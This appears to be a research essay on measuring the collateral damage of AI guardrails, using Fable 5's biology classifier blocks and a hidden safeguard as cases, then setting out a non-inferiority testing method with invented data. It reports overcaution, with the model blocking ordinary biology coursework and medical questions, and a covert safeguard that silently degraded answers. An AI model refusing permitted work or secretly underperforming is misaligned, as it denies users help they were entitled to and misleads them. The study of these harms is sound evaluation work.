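A session rate also depends on how long sessions are. If each request has a chance *p* of setting off the guardrail, independently of the others, then a session of *m* requests has a chance

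$$1-(1-p)^m$$

of at least one block. With *p* at 0.2%, that is 2% for ten requests and 18% for a hundred. Real blocks cluster, because the offending text stays in the conversation, but long tasks still offer more chances for something to go wrong. In the system card's results on Terminal-Bench, a set of demanding computer tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ended up with Opus, far above the 5% for ordinary sessions.

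Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that benchmark, against 88.0% for Mythos 5. If the whole difference came from the trials that switched models, those trials scored about 18 points lower on average. This estimate is uncertain because each model had only 445 trials, so the difference could be partly chance.

### What scientists complained about

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the post alongside bug reports from other users, one of whom couldn't get help editing a CV for a job in application security. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

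Complaints like these are useful for finding kinds of errors that nobody had tested for, but like the reported moderation cases, they don't show how often those errors occur.

Anthropic's defence was that the model's abilities had advanced faster than the company's ability to tell good uses from bad ones. The August post gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work could look the same whether it came from a drug company or a poisoner. Anthropic's own tests also gave it reason to worry. In one exercise, described in the system card, teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model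 by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology.

How much harm the launch did to biologists depends on the baseline. Anthropic's argument relies on a comparison with Opus 4.8, the best Claude model open to the public the day before. Biologists could still use that model after the launch, so by this comparison they lost very little. The scientists' complaints rely on a comparison with an unguarded Fable 5, by which biologists lost everything the new model added in their field.

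Users can be charged for a false positive, which is one loss by either standard and isn't included in any refusal rate. According to the help page, which dates from after the launch, Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

### A standard benchmark, split by subject

An anonymous, undated web document, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows that an outside tester could find the damage with little work. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 got the same 120 questions as a control.

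| MMLU subject | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 questions and Opus 4.8 blocked none. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses work by detecting chemicals.

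The overall rate of 36% means little, because the tester took half the subjects from in or near biology. The four affected subjects make up only about 5% of MMLU. At the rates in the table, the blocks would cover about 4% of the full exam, and perhaps some more from subjects such as anatomy. A developer who looked only at the total might have attributed a drop of that size to something else, but the breakdown by subject makes the cause obvious.

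With only 15 questions per subject, the measured block rates are imprecise. The true rate for high-school biology was probably above 78%, while the rate for virology could have been anywhere from 45% to 92%. The document emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the two rates were equal, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 blocked no computer security questions, but its true block rate there could still be nearly 20%. The difference between biology and subjects such as mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

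The informal test also covers only one configuration of a classifier that Anthropic could change at any time. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and counted a question as blocked when the tool returned an error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code the model switch could happen automatically and appear only in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. If any of the 77 answers counted as unblocked came from Opus, the classifier blocked more than 43 questions.

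Opus 4.8, the control, answered every question that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic had also chosen Opus 4.8 to take over blocked requests, so blocking these questions kept no knowledge from anyone. The blocks were a side effect of drawing the boundary quickly, as the company more or less conceded.

### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. To build it, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet.

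Everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, lab results and coursework, benefited most. Doctors could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fallbacks could drop by 85% overall without any change for researchers. Suppose everyday questions made up 90% of the old fallbacks and research questions made up the other 10%. If the update released 94% of the everyday questions and none of the research questions, total fallbacks would drop by about 85%. The real proportions may be different, but the list of subjects that still fell back suggests a similar pattern.

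The company has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it described a reduction in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described a reduction in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description covers fewer kinds of requests because it excludes research. If it is the accurate one, fallbacks across all biology requests fell by less than 85%, unless research fallbacks fell just as much.

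Neither version would fully account for the people who had left. A company can avoid part of the problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests. But if those requests date from July, after weeks of near-total blocking, they contain fewer research questions than scientists would have sent to a model that answered them.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive narrows the count further. It classes requests as clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harm), very likely benign but inside a safety margin, or clearly benign. The classifier is meant to block dual-use requests, so sending a vaccine researcher's dual-use request to the weaker model does not count as an error. This is a legitimate policy choice, and the company deserves some credit for stating it openly. But the reported false positives could fall to zero while professional biologists were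 still blocked from the stronger model.

Two months of work removed most of the loss for everyday biology, and the company says it did not give up the protection it wanted. The June blocks on coursework and symptoms were therefore avoidable in principle, though perhaps not by 9 June.

### Verified access for life scientists

Anthropic checks who professional users are through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users a model with biology safeguards suited to research and keeps the other safeguards in place. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, requests about life-science research still went to Opus models. By then, the company had enrolled the programme's first participants in partnership with the US government, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organisations.

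By mid-November, life scientists could apply for the next model through the same programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with the safeguards for general users and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% without them, an average loss of 0.7 points. For protein design, the page gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%. A protein designer using Fable would want to know its score too, because the average loss on general research tasks doesn't show how much the safeguards affect protein design.

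Verification can spare a university virologist most of the collateral damage, but it does less for a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory outside the countries the programme covers. It also lowers Fable's refusal rate, even if the classifiers stay the same, because approved biologists now send Mythos the requests most likely to trigger them. To compare refusal rates fairly over time, a developer would have to count Fable and Mythos users together.

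### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at requests to help develop advanced AI models. According to a passage of the original system card that Willison (2026) preserved, the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as changing the user's prompt or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. It produced no notice and no fallback, so the user would get a worse answer without any way of knowing.

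*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share would be much higher within those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to 30% of their requests. If they were unusually heavy users and sent 1%, it would have weakened responses to 3%.

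The company said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to build. An invisible one could have a narrower target and, the company said, very few false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces this explanation and the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff".

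Critics objected to both parts. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it appalling to lose access to tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects depend on machine learning. Anthropic maintained that the safeguard was narrowly targeted and would not affect the vast majority of AI research.

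Within about two days, the company agreed to make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with flagged requests about biology. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

Complaints are a misleading measure in a case like this. A person who gets a poor answer without explanation will probably blame the model or their own question. They don't know there was a block, so they don't report it or rephrase to get around it. Complaints would probably have risen after the change, even though users were better informed. Only someone with access to both the restricted and the unrestricted model could have measured the loss, by comparing the two models' answers to the same requests. At launch, only Anthropic and a few partners had that access.

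### People who are missing from the logs

Some people avoid chatbots for reasons unrelated to guardrails, so a traffic sample gives them little or no weight. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied one such group in *I had nobody to turn to*. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships.

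Across 15 specific situations, such as preparing for a new sexual experience, LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to have used a chatbot. The 95% interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. Transgender participants were the most wary, with only a third feeling positive about chatbots in general, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants.

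Privacy was one reason participants avoided chatbots. One feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people, and tried not to leave a record. Others distrusted the accuracy of the answers or disliked how readily chatbots agree with users.

The people who did use chatbots for these questions often had few alternatives. Some couldn't afford a therapist, and others hadn't told anyone about their sexuality. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected a chatbot to be less biased than the people around her. A transgender man wanted a simple overview of testosterone's effects because online sources disagreed.

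This affects how much a user loses when a request is blocked. A refusal that most users can get around with a minute on a search engine may have a much larger *h*, in the earlier notation, for someone with nobody else to ask, but both count equally in a refusal rate. Such users may also meet more refusals, since the models in Zahraei's study refused survey questions about LGBTQ+ people more often than those on any other topic. Those were opinion questions, though, and models may refuse health questions less often.

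The survey is too small and too selective to supply weights for a reference distribution. Hobbs and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research platform, and set quotas for LGBTQ+ and transgender people. They discarded 27 of the 100 completed responses because they were poor quality, showed signs of automation or were mostly in languages other than English. Of the remaining 73 people, 28 lived in the United States and about 70% were under 35. The comparison group had only 13 people, too few to represent everyone who is not LGBTQ+.

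The questions covered how often people used chatbots, how comfortable they felt and what they would or wouldn't ask. The answers can identify topics worth testing, such as hormone treatment or coming out, and explain why logs may contain too few examples of them. Measuring collateral damage would also require survey questions about whether a chatbot had ever refused to help and what the person did next.

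## Building a reference set

Suppose a developer plans to add a biology guardrail to a chat service and wants to claim that legitimate users will lose nothing that matters. The guardrail sends every request it flags to a weaker model. This example and all its results are invented, but a real developer could test such a claim in the same six steps:

1. State what the guardrail targets.
2. List the people who legitimately work near the target or write in ways that resemble it.
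3. Draw test material from ordinary traffic, graded neighbours, matched variants and searched failures.
4. Fix the groups, their weights and the largest acceptable loss for each before seeing any results.
5. Keep the test items out of training and tuning.
6. Report each group's loss beside the average.

### The target and the people near it

"Dangerous biology" is too vague a target for deciding whether blocking a question about vaccine storage was a mistake. A more usable target is instructions that would help someone make a pathogen more contagious, more lethal or harder to treat. The developer separately lists the legitimate work it is prepared to block, such as rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. As a quick check, two people can sort 50 borderline requests using only the written statement. If they often disagree, graders will later disagree about which blocks were errors.

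The people whose requests fall near this target include virologists, clinicians and biology students, but also poultry farmers with a sick flock and novelists writing about a plague. Requests in a dialect that is rare in the classifier's training data may resemble the target only in their wording.

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) treats it as a series of choices with tradeoffs. One choice is whether to define groups by social categories or by observable properties. A guardrail reacts to observable features of the text, so the test items have to vary those features. Social categories, such as a profession or a community of speakers, are more useful for deciding whom to consult and describing who bears the loss.

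Another choice is who designs the test. The guardrail's engineers may not know that virologists routinely ask how to concentrate virus from sewage, or whether dialect speakers would type a given test sentence. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* reports interviews with 33 practitioners at three technology companies, who had trouble designing disaggregated evaluations, including choosing how to measure performance. Members of the affected groups should therefore help choose the groups, write the items and decide how large a loss would matter. The developer should pay them, and some of them should have no other ties to the company. They usually can't run the whole test themselves, because outsiders rarely have access to the model without its guardrail.

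The list of groups could go on indefinitely. Ten yes-or-no characteristics already give 1,024 combinations, and some combinations matter. For example, a guardrail might accept virology questions in standard English and cooking questions in a dialect, but block virology questions in that dialect. The best approach is to formally test a handful of groups, chosen for their exposure or for how much they stand to lose, and to explore the rest without drawing firm conclusions. People outside the company can then propose additions for the next round. No way of choosing the list can include a group that nobody thought of.

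Group labels also raise privacy problems, since a leaked record that someone is transgender or belongs to a minority could harm them. A developer can avoid most of this by labelling test items instead of users. Paid volunteers write the prompts, and the file records only the dialect and a random code for the author. But the problem returns if the developer wants to know what share of real traffic comes from speakers of that dialect. The developer could ask users, though some would have good reasons not to answer. Running a dialect classifier on their messages may amount to guessing their ethnicity without consent. For some groups it is better not to estimate the share.

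### Four sources of test material

The reference set starts with ordinary traffic, because it includes inputs that no test author would invent. The developer draws 5,000 harmless messages at random from its logs. An average over this sample weights each group of users by how many messages it sends. If virologists send 0.1% of messages, only about five in the sample will be theirs.

Graded neighbours, which are harmless requests at several distances from the target, fill that gap. Virologists write 400 of them, ranging from handling patient samples in a diagnostic laboratory to general microbiology. Clinicians and biology students contribute 1,500 requests each, many of them questions they had actually asked. For unlearning, predicting the damage before training could show which distances need the most requests.

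To make matched variants, the developer asks native speakers of two dialects to rewrite ordinary health and biology questions as they would type them. It gets 1,000 questions in dialect A but only 150 in dialect B, because it recruited too few speakers of B. It keeps the standard English versions in the file to check whether wording alone caused a loss.

Searched failures come from an automated search against an early version of the guardrail. They reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, but the developer can't use them to estimate a failure rate. To get one, the developer can follow Pope and colleagues, who test each proposed difference only on prompts that weren't used to propose it. For example, if the search finds that the guardrail blocks a question about yogurt cultures, someone who hasn't seen that question writes new ones about fermentation, and the test includes only the new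 ones.

Expert-written items are expensive. If a virologist charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write and check each item, 400 items cost $20,000. A large developer can afford that, but a university group releasing an open model may not be able to, and would have to share a set with others. Developers can save money on grading. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that items on which two versions of a model get the same result add cost but no evidence about which version is better. A guardrail changes only the answers to flagged requests, so graders need to read only those. The unflagged items still count in the total, since dropping them would inflate the loss rate. Saving money doesn't help when a speciality has only a few dozen experts, several of whom may already advise the developer.

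### Fixing the rules and protecting the items

Before the test, the developer writes down the groups, weights, margins and grading rules, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the company. The weights matter because changing them can greatly change the average computed from the same results.

Even a careful plan can leave room for choice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited claims that compressed models (smaller versions that cost less to run) are as good as the originals. The registered plan seemed to allow two readings of which margin to apply. Under one reading, 5 of 12 claims relied on too few test items. Singh later withdrew that reading as a mistake, and after other corrections the count was 1 of 11.

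The engineers must keep the test items out of the training data and must not use them to choose the guardrail's threshold. The people who write training examples should not also write the test. Peleg and colleagues took a similar precaution in their unlearning experiments. They had one language model paraphrase the training questions and another paraphrase the test questions, so that the methods could not succeed by learning one model's writing style. If the developer repairs the guardrail using failures from the test, those items become tuning data, like a retain set that is also used as the test, and the next round needs new ones.

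If the developer publishes the whole reference set, it and its competitors will probably optimise against the items, even if only by accident as copies spread into training data. The developer can publish the design and a sample of items and keep the rest private, but then outsiders have to trust a result they can't reproduce. An independent auditor who holds the items would reduce this problem, though every score the auditor reports still gives the developer some information to tune against. Replacing items regularly slows this tuning, but it takes more expert time and makes results less comparable from year to year.

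### Showing that a loss is small

When a test finds no significant difference, the guardrail may be harmless, or the test may have been too small to detect the harm. Drug regulators have the same problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, reverses the usual burden of proof. The test starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least some margin *M*, and the data have to rule this out. For a guardrail that costs a group *d* points, the two hypotheses are

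$$H_0: d \ge M \qquad\qquad H_1: d < M$$

Graders who don't know which system wrote an answer mark it as adequate or inadequate. Out of *n* items, suppose *b* had an adequate answer only without the guardrail and *c* only with it, because the weaker model sometimes does better by luck. The estimated loss is $\hat d=(b-c)/n$. Using the variance that Kübler and colleagues give for paired results, the guardrail passes if

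$$\hat d+z\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat d^{\,2}\right)}<M$$

With *z* = 1.96, the left-hand side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A claim of equivalence would require the whole interval to lie between −*M* and *M*, but for collateral damage only the upper end matters, because improvements don't count as damage.

In the invented test, 34 of the 1,500 items from biology students lost an adequate answer and 10 gained one. The estimated loss is 24/1,500, or 1.6 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.0293-0.0003)/1{,}500}$, or 0.44 points, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so students do lose something. But the guardrail passes because the whole interval is below 3 points, the margin at which the developer agreed to treat a loss as serious.

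Researchers still rarely test claims about AI models this way. Singh examined 16 claims of equivalence for compressed models, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

The result means little if the margin is too wide. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what loss is acceptable, especially where evidence is sparse. It strongly discourages changing the margin after the results are in. It also rejects widening the margin because the treatment should have other benefits or because a large enough trial isn't feasible. Likewise, a guardrail's developer should not allow virologists a bigger loss because the guardrail protects the public or because virologists are hard to recruit. The developer should instead weigh the protection in the final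 decision about whether to launch.

Some published margins would be far too wide for this purpose. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a 10-point margin to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four of the 12 models tested had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but their scores still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for comparing puzzles, but with enough test items, a guardrail that deprived users of one adequate answer in twelve could also pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of a different kind of intervention, tried a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested. It labels the analysis exploratory because the researchers had already seen the main results.

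A narrow margin needs more data. For an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is zero, the number of items is about

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{M}\right)^2 p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items whose result changes in either direction, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the *z* used for the interval and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The difficulty of the questions matters less than one might expect. In Singh's data on compressed models, typically 14% of results changed on MMLU and 4.8% on the harder GPQA. With a slightly less strict interval and a 2-point margin, MMLU therefore needed 2,164 items and GPQA only 749. Unlearning can change many answers in both directions, so it may need much larger tests than a guardrail does.

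Poor test material also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. EMA warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Almost any biology guardrail would pass on a set of cooking questions, and adding more of them would only make the result look more certain. Drug trials can check for this problem with a placebo group, which shows whether the trial could have detected an ineffective drug. Similarly, the developer could run the same items through a deliberately bad guardrail, such as one that blocks every message containing the word "virus". If the set shows hardly any loss with the bad guardrail, it is not fit to judge the real one.

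### Several groups at once

Each test has a 2.5% chance of passing a group whose true loss is exactly at the margin. If five groups were all at the margin and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. In *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, Dobson and Murphy (2022) give the example of five tests that must each meet a 1% standard to keep the overall risk at 5%. For the guardrail, this widens the intervals from 95% to 99% and raises *z* from 1.96 to 2.576. The upper end of the interval for biology students rises from 2.5 to 2.7 points, still below their margin of 3.

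Whether the developer needs this correction depends on the claim. The correction is unnecessary if the developer wants to claim only that no tested group loses more than its margin, and will do so only if all five pass. That claim is false only if at least one group's true loss reaches its margin, and such a group has at most a 2.5% chance of passing its own test. Dobson and Murphy call this the intersection-union principle. However, if each group has an 80% chance of passing when nothing is wrong, and the results are independent, all five pass only 33% of the time. The developer in the example uses the correction because it wants to make a separate claim about each group.

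Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass as more groups are added. It has the opposite effect in an ordinary test for differences, because each added group raises the standard of evidence the developer must meet before reporting damage to any group. A company could therefore make its guardrail look better by testing 50 groups instead of five.

A milder correction makes sense for the exploratory groups, because their purpose is to find problems. Pope and colleagues control the false discovery rate at 5%, so about one in twenty reported differences may be a false alarm. The developer can then check each suspected problem with new items.

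### The average passes and virologists fail

The developer set a margin of 2 points for clinicians, who may need an answer while treating a patient, 3 points for the other groups, and 1 point for the average. Losses and margins in the table are in percentage points.

| Group | Items | Answers lost / gained | Loss | 99% interval | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (average) | 5,000 | 20 / 5 | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.6 | 1 | Pass |
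| Clinicians | 1,500 | 20 / 8 | 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.7 | 2 | Pass |
| Biology students | 1,500 | 34 / 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 | 3 | Pass |
| Virologists | 400 | 52 / 4 | 12.0 | 7.4 to 16.6 | 3 | Fail |
| Speakers of dialect A | 1,000 | 14 / 9 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | 3 | Pass |
| Speakers of dialect B | 150 | 3 / 3 | 0.0 | −4.2 to 4.2 | 3 | Not shown |

The guardrail passes easily on average, although virologists lose 12 adequate answers for every 100 requests. They make up 0.1% of traffic, so their loss adds only 0.012 points to the average. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the guardrail's failure for virologists, since even the lower end of their interval is more than twice the margin.

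The intervals treat the items as independent, but requests by the same virologist probably resemble each other. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes non-inferiority tests for such clustered data. Suppose 20 virologists wrote 20 items each, and the results for items by the same person had a correlation of 0.05. The variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, so the 400 items would be equivalent to about 205 independent ones. The interval would widen to between 5.6 and 18.4 points, and the guardrail would still fail.

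The observed loss for dialect B is zero, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than 4 points, so finding no difference is not enough. The formula is also only approximate with so few changed answers. If 4% of results keep changing, the developer needs about 520 items for a good chance of settling the question at a 3-point margin. Until then, it should report that it doesn't know. It shouldn't combine the two dialects to get a pass, because a filter can work well on one dialect and badly on another.

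The developer should publish the whole table, including the number of items. Readers who consider 3 points too much can then compare the upper end of each interval with their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly reports the tightest margin that its data support. EMA prefers to base formal conclusions on the margin set in advance, because tightening it afterward can raise the risk of error when a trial tests several outcomes. The developer can do both by using the original margin for its own decision and publishing the intervals for other readers.

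The table should also give each group's score before the guardrail was added, because the pass criterion covers only the change in score. Even equal scores would not settle whether the service is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities.

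### When protection can't wait

After a failure, the developer would ideally repair the guardrail and test it again on new virology items. That could take weeks, during which the model would either stay off the market or run without the protection. The developer can avoid some of this delay by preparing the target, the groups and most of the items while its engineers are still building the guardrail, since these don't depend on the finished version. It can also launch with the stricter guardrail and give verified virologists another way to access the stronger model.

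Sometimes neither is possible in time. EMA treats a non-inferiority result as one part of a wider judgement of benefits and risks, so passing does not guarantee approval. By the same logic, failing need not rule out a launch if the danger is serious and immediate. The developer would then have to announce that the guardrail failed the test for virologists, say by how much, and set a date for the next test. The test cannot show how much lost research a given reduction in the risk of an engineered epidemic would justify. The people deciding will usually have a much better estimate of the loss than of the risk.
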